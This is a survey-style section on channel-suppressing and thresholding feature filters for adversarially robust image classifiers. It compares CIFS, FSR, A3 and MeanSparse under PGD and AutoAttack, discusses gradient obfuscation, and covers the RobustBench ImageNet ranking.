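Since 2019, researchers have proposed many other modules for cleaning features inside adversarially trained networks. Most strengthen or weaken whole channels rather than comparing positions in the feature map, as non-local means does. Their gains are often much smaller under AutoAttack than under ordinary PGD, and two lower accuracy under AutoAttack. Only one such module appears among the leading ImageNet models on the main public ranking, and it has no clear benefit there.

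### Suppressing harmful channels

A ResNet-18 computes each class score as a weighted sum of its averaged final channels, so the weights show whether activity in a channel counts for or against a class. *CIFS* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) used these weights to study how attacks change features on CIFAR-10. In a normally trained network, attacked images strongly activated channels that count against the true class. Adversarial training reduced this effect, but attacked images still produced much higher activations than clean ones in about 150 of the 512 channels.

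Xie and colleagues looked for noise in the form of activations at the wrong positions in a feature map, whereas here the wrong channels are active. Averaging over positions would do little to suppress a channel that is wrongly active across the whole map.

An earlier module, channel-wise activation suppressing (CAS), learns the importance of each channel from an auxiliary classifier attached to the layer. Yan and colleagues object that nobody had shown that the channels it suppresses are the harmful ones. Their own module, channel-wise importance-based feature selection (CIFS), estimates each channel's effect directly:

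1. A small probe network, attached to the layer, makes a preliminary prediction from the feature map z.
2. The module computes how the probe's k highest class scores would change if every activation in channel c rose by the same small amount δ_c. This is the channel's relevance, g_c.
3. It converts the relevance into a multiplier m_c and rescales the channel.

With p_i as the probe's score for class i, one version of the calculation is

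$$g_c = \frac{\partial}{\partial \delta_c}\sum_{i\in \text{top-}k} p_i(z+\delta)\Big|_{\delta=0}, \qquad m_c = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha g_c}}, \qquad \tilde z_c = m_c z_c$$

The constant α sets how sharply the module separates helpful channels from harmful ones. Yan and colleagues use at least two classes because similar classes share features. If the probe classifies a dog as a cat, keeping the channels relevant to both classes preserves much of the useful information. The probe trains with the rest of the network, and during training the true label replaces its top prediction.

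Suppose α = 10 and three channels, each with an activation of 2, have relevances of 0.5, 0.1 and −0.3. The multipliers are 0.99, 0.73 and 0.05, so the activations become 1.99, 1.46 and 0.09. If an attacker changes the probe's top classes so that the third relevance becomes +0.3, that channel's multiplier rises to 0.95, and the module passes on a channel it should have suppressed. An attack adapted to CIFS should therefore try to fool the probe as well as the final classifier.

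Yan and colleagues report that CIFS raised a ResNet-18's accuracy under 100-step PGD by 4 points on CIFAR-10.

### Rescaling instead of suppressing

Feature separation and recalibration (FSR), from 2023, is based on the idea that non-robust features still contain useful information. A learned mask splits the features into robust and non-robust parts. A small extra network then adjusts the non-robust part instead of discarding it.

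Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, point out that such a network differs little from ordinary layers, which makes its contribution hard to interpret. The same question about capacity came up with the denoising blocks. The paper's alternative, A3, has only one learned matrix and adds 0.27 million parameters to a ResNet-18 with 11.17 million, compared with 1.26 million for FSR.

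A3 averages each channel over all positions, and the learned matrix turns these averages into a mask m with a value close to 0 or 1 for each channel. It then adds up the absolute activations in each channel to get a magnitude a_c and computes

$$s_1=\sum_c a_c, \qquad s_2=\sum_c m_c a_c, \qquad f=\frac{\ln(1+s_2)}{\ln(1+s_1)}$$

The output for channel c is

$$z^{\text{att}}_c = z_c\left[1 - f\,m_c-(1-f)(1-m_c)\right]$$

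If the mask is exactly 0 or 1, this multiplies the masked channels by 1 − f and all the others by f.

For example, suppose four channels have magnitudes of 40, 30, 20 and 10, and the mask selects the last two. Then s₁ = 100, s₂ = 30 and f ≈ 0.74, so the magnitudes become 29.8, 22.3, 5.1 and 2.6. The masked channels lose about three-quarters of their strength and the others about a quarter. Without the logarithm, f would be the masked share, 0.3, and the module would weaken the unmasked channels more than the masked ones.

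During training, A3 also computes an amplified copy of the features by changing the minus signs in the formula to plus signs. One extra loss term penalises the network when the attenuated features give a worse prediction than the amplified ones. Another pulls together the logits for a clean image and its attacked copy, as ALP did, and pushes them away from the logits for the amplified features. At test time, the network uses only the attenuated features.

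### Four modules under AutoAttack

Gonçalves and colleagues compared these modules on two architectures, ResNet-18 and the larger WideResNet-34-10, and on three datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet). They used three training methods, which were plain adversarial training, TRADES, and MART, which gives extra weight to misclassified images. Each of the 18 combinations had a baseline without a module. They trained every network against 10-step PGD at ε = 8 and tested it with the same perturbation budget.

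The table gives changes from the baseline in percentage points. The first two columns of results are for a ResNet-18 with plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10, where the baseline scored 47.5% under 100-step PGD and 44.3% under AutoAttack.

| Module | 100-step PGD | AutoAttack | Average over 18 combinations, AutoAttack | Combinations improved, AutoAttack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CAS | +1.4 | −0.9 | −1.3 | 0 |
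| CIFS | +1.9 | −0.6 | −1.1 | 0 |
| FSR | +2.5 | +1.6 | +0.2 | 14 |
| A3 | +9.5 | +3.0 | +2.3 | 18 |

CAS and CIFS lowered accuracy under AutoAttack in every combination. The losses are small, from 0.5 to 2.1 points, but 18 out of 18 is hard to attribute to chance, even though the combinations share datasets and architectures.

The reversal may occur because the gradient through the channel mask gives PGD a poor search direction. Alternatively, the modules may leave fewer wrong classes within reach, so that an untargeted attack more often moves toward a class it can't reach, as Gowal and colleagues suggested for the denoising blocks. AutoAttack's targeted and black-box attacks would expose either problem.

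FSR's benefit depends on the network and the data. It improved the ResNet-18 by 0.3 to 1.6 points in all six CIFAR combinations. It made the WideResNet worse by 1.4 points on CIFAR-100 with plain adversarial training and by 1.8 points with MART.

A3 has the best results of the four, but its developers ran all the tests themselves, and they tuned its settings on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18. Another module, EMFF, beat it in two of the Tiny ImageNet combinations, and none of the 18 combinations uses full ImageNet. Two rows for RiFT, a fine-tuning method in the same comparison, repeat all seven accuracies listed for a network with different training, which looks like a copying error.

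### How much of A3's gain comes from the filter

Gonçalves and colleagues also changed what A3 does at test time without retraining the network, which makes it possible to separate the effect of the filter from the effect of training with it. The table gives the ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent.

| Network at test time | Clean images | 100-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Trained without A3 | 85.04 | 47.51 | 44.28 |
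| Trained with A3, masked channels deleted | 85.04 | 48.27 | 46.55 |
| Trained with A3, module switched off | 85.11 | 48.87 | 46.72 |
| Trained with A3, module on | 84.37 | 57.01 | 47.28 |
| Trained with A3, features amplified | 84.16 | 47.81 | 45.92 |

With the module switched off, the network keeps 2.4 of the 3.0 points that A3 adds under AutoAttack. Even amplifying the features, which should make the network less robust, leaves it 1.6 points above the baseline. Most of the benefit therefore comes from what the network learned during training. Rescaling the features at test time adds only about 0.6 points, or 56 of the 10,000 test images.

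The extra losses explain part of the training effect. Without the ranking loss, which compares the attenuated and amplified predictions, accuracy under AutoAttack falls to 45.4%. The baseline had neither of the extra losses, so the 3.0-point difference reflects the combined effect of the module and the losses. A useful control would be a ResNet-18 without the module, trained with a loss that matches the logits of clean and attacked images.

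The 57.0% under PGD looks like an overestimate. In a ResNet-18, A3 sits just before the final averaging and the linear classifier. Multiplying all the features by the same positive number at that point scales every class score equally, apart from the classifier's constant terms, and so hardly ever changes the predicted class. Dividing A3's output by f gives a network that leaves the unmasked channels alone and multiplies the masked ones by

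$$\frac{1-f}{f}$$

In the four-channel example, this value is about 0.34. Whenever f is above one half, the value lies between 0, which deletes the masked channels, and 1, which leaves the module off. You would therefore expect A3's robust accuracy to be close to that of those two versions. Under AutoAttack, A3 reaches 47.3%, compared with 46.6% and 46.7% for the other two. Under PGD, however, its accuracy is more than 8 points above both.

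The most likely explanation is that PGD works poorly through the module. The attack can raise the usual loss by lowering f, which makes the network less confident without changing its answer. One of AutoAttack's losses ignores the overall scale of the scores, so it avoids this problem. The confidence figures fit this explanation. On images misclassified under PGD, average confidence was 63.8% for the baseline and 43.8% for the network with A3.

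Replacing the logarithm with the plain share s₂/s₁ follows the same pattern: it lowers accuracy by 7.5 points under 100-step PGD but by only 0.4 under AutoAttack.

Gonçalves and colleagues designed A3 to be differentiable so that it would not hide gradients, but a differentiable module can still produce gradients that are unhelpful to an attack. They report only standard attacks. An attack adapted to A3 could craft images against the network with the module off, where PGD works much better, and then test them with the module on. The mask formula also includes random noise, so if the noise stays on at test time, the attack should average its gradients over several draws.

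The module's effect also depends on its position. Placing it after both the third and fourth blocks of the ResNet-18 reduced accuracy under AutoAttack to 36.9%, 7.4 points below the baseline. In the WideResNet, moving it to the first block lowered accuracy by 5.6 points compared with having no module. Weakening channels can evidently destroy useful information, even when the network trains with the filter from the start.

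### Thresholds and adaptive attacks

Filters with thresholds are harder to test because their output can stay constant and then jump. One example is k-winners-take-all, which keeps the k largest activations in a layer and sets the others to zero. With k = 2, it turns (0.9, 0.6, 0.5, 0.1) into (0.9, 0.6, 0, 0). Raising the third value to 0.61 changes the output to (0.9, 0, 0.61, 0). An attacker could exploit this jump but could not detect it from the gradient at the starting point, because the third output is constant there. Gonçalves and colleagues note that later work on adaptive attacks found gradient obfuscation in this defence.

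MeanSparse, from 2024, also uses a threshold, but its developers add it to an adversarially trained network after training. It follows the network's activation functions and removes small deviations from a channel's mean μ. With a threshold t, the operation on an activation x is

$$\mathrm{MS}(x)=\begin{cases}\mu & \text{if } |x-\mu|\le t\\ x & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The idea is that small variations around the mean contribute little to classification on clean images, but an attacker can exploit them. Suppose the mean μ is 0.5 and the threshold t is 0.2. Activations of 0.35, 0.6 and 0.9 become 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9. An attack that moves the second activation from 0.6 to 0.65 does not change the output, but one that moves it to 0.75 raises the output from 0.5 to 0.75, so a change of 0.15 becomes one of 0.25. The filter therefore removes changes that stay within the threshold but magnifies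 some that cross it.

The gradient is zero inside the threshold, which can stop PGD from finding such a crossing. An attacker can easily get around this by computing gradients through the unfiltered network, which has exactly the same weights, and using them against the filtered one, much as Athalye and colleagues did with input transformations.

MeanSparse's developers reported that accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 71.07% to 72.08% on CIFAR-10 and from 59.56% to 59.64% on ImageNet. *RobustBench*, the public ranking by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, gives lower figures for the filtered networks. The table compares the robust accuracy (%) of each filtered network with that of the unfiltered network that has the same architecture and nearly the same clean accuracy.

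| Dataset and budget | Network | Without filter | With MeanSparse | Change (points) |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ImageNet, ε = 4 | Swin-L | 59.56 | 58.92 | −0.64 |
| ImageNet, ε = 4 | ConvNeXt-L | 58.48 | 58.22 | −0.26 |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8 | WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71 | 73.10 | −0.61 |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8 | RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07 | 68.94 | −2.13 |
| CIFAR-100, ε = 8 | WideResNet-70-16 | 42.66 | 42.25 | −0.41 |

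The filtered network ranks below its partner in all five pairs. For the RaWideResNet, the listed accuracy is 3.1 points lower than its developers reported, which changes a one-point gain into a two-point loss.

The most likely reason is a stronger attack. RobustBench runs AutoAttack as standard but also accepts results from adaptive attacks, and Croce and colleagues want to list the best known robust accuracy for each model. The table does not show which attack produced each figure.

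This also means that the pairs may not be fully matched. If the filtered networks faced a special attack and the others faced only AutoAttack, the unfiltered networks might also score lower under the special attack. The negative changes are therefore weak evidence that MeanSparse does harm, but they do undermine the reported gains, especially the one on ImageNet, which was only 0.08 points, or four of the 5,000 images that RobustBench uses.

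*AdvFilter* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2021) filters pixels instead of features, using a neural network to predict a separate small filter for every pixel of the image. Huang and colleagues tested a preliminary version with a normally trained ResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet-like photographs. Filtering raised accuracy from 26.8% to 54.9% at ε ≈ 0.26 on the 0–255 scale, but only from 0% to 0.4% at ε ≈ 2.6. The attacks in this test targeted the classifier without accounting for the filter. Huang and colleagues also combined pixel filtering with adversarially trained networks, including Xie and colleagues' feature-denoising model. Any gain from that combination would come from the pixel filter, so it would not measure the value of the denoising blocks.

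### The RobustBench ranking for ImageNet

To limit gradient obfuscation, RobustBench accepts only defences that generally have non-zero gradients, always give the same output for the same image, and do not run an optimisation procedure at test time. The table shows the top seven ImageNet entries and, for comparison, two networks from the ResNet family. All figures are percentages, and robust accuracy is measured at ε = 4.

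| Place | Architecture | Feature filter | Clean images | Robust accuracy |
|---:|---|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | Swin-L | None | 78.62 | 59.68 |
| 2 | Swin-L | None | 78.92 | 59.56 |
| 3 | Swin-L | MeanSparse | 78.80 | 58.92 |
| 4 | ConvNeXtV2-L and Swin-L combined | None | 81.48 | 58.50 |
| 5 | ConvNeXt-L | None | 78.02 | 58.48 |
| 6 | ConvNeXt-L | MeanSparse | 77.92 | 58.22 |
| 7 | ConvNeXt-L with a convolutional stem | None | 77.00 | 57.70 |
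| 17 | RaWideResNet-101-2 | None | 73.44 | 48.94 |
| 25 | ResNet-50 | None | 64.02 | 34.96 |

Large transformers and modern convolutional networks (the ConvNeXt models) lead the ranking. The first entry uses masked image modelling, in which a network learns to reconstruct hidden parts of images. It leads the second by only six images out of 5,000. No entry is labelled as using Xie and colleagues' denoising blocks, and CAS, CIFS, FSR and A3 are also absent.

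The ranking is no longer fully current. Its newest ImageNet entries date from September 2024, and in August 2025 the open-source software tracker Ecosyste.ms listed the last change to the RobustBench code as 31 March 2025. Reznik and colleagues list 62.3% for a Swin-L, which is higher than any entry in the ranking, though the difference could come from the test images as well as from a better model.

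RobustBench's table does not list training data, so it cannot show how much extra images or pre-training contributed to the top entries' results. Architecture explains only part of the differences between entries. Four entries use Swin-B, a smaller version of Swin-L, and their robust accuracy ranges from 38.3% to 56.2%. Training the same architecture differently therefore changed robust accuracy by up to 18 points, while adding MeanSparse to an already trained network changed its listed accuracy by less than one point.
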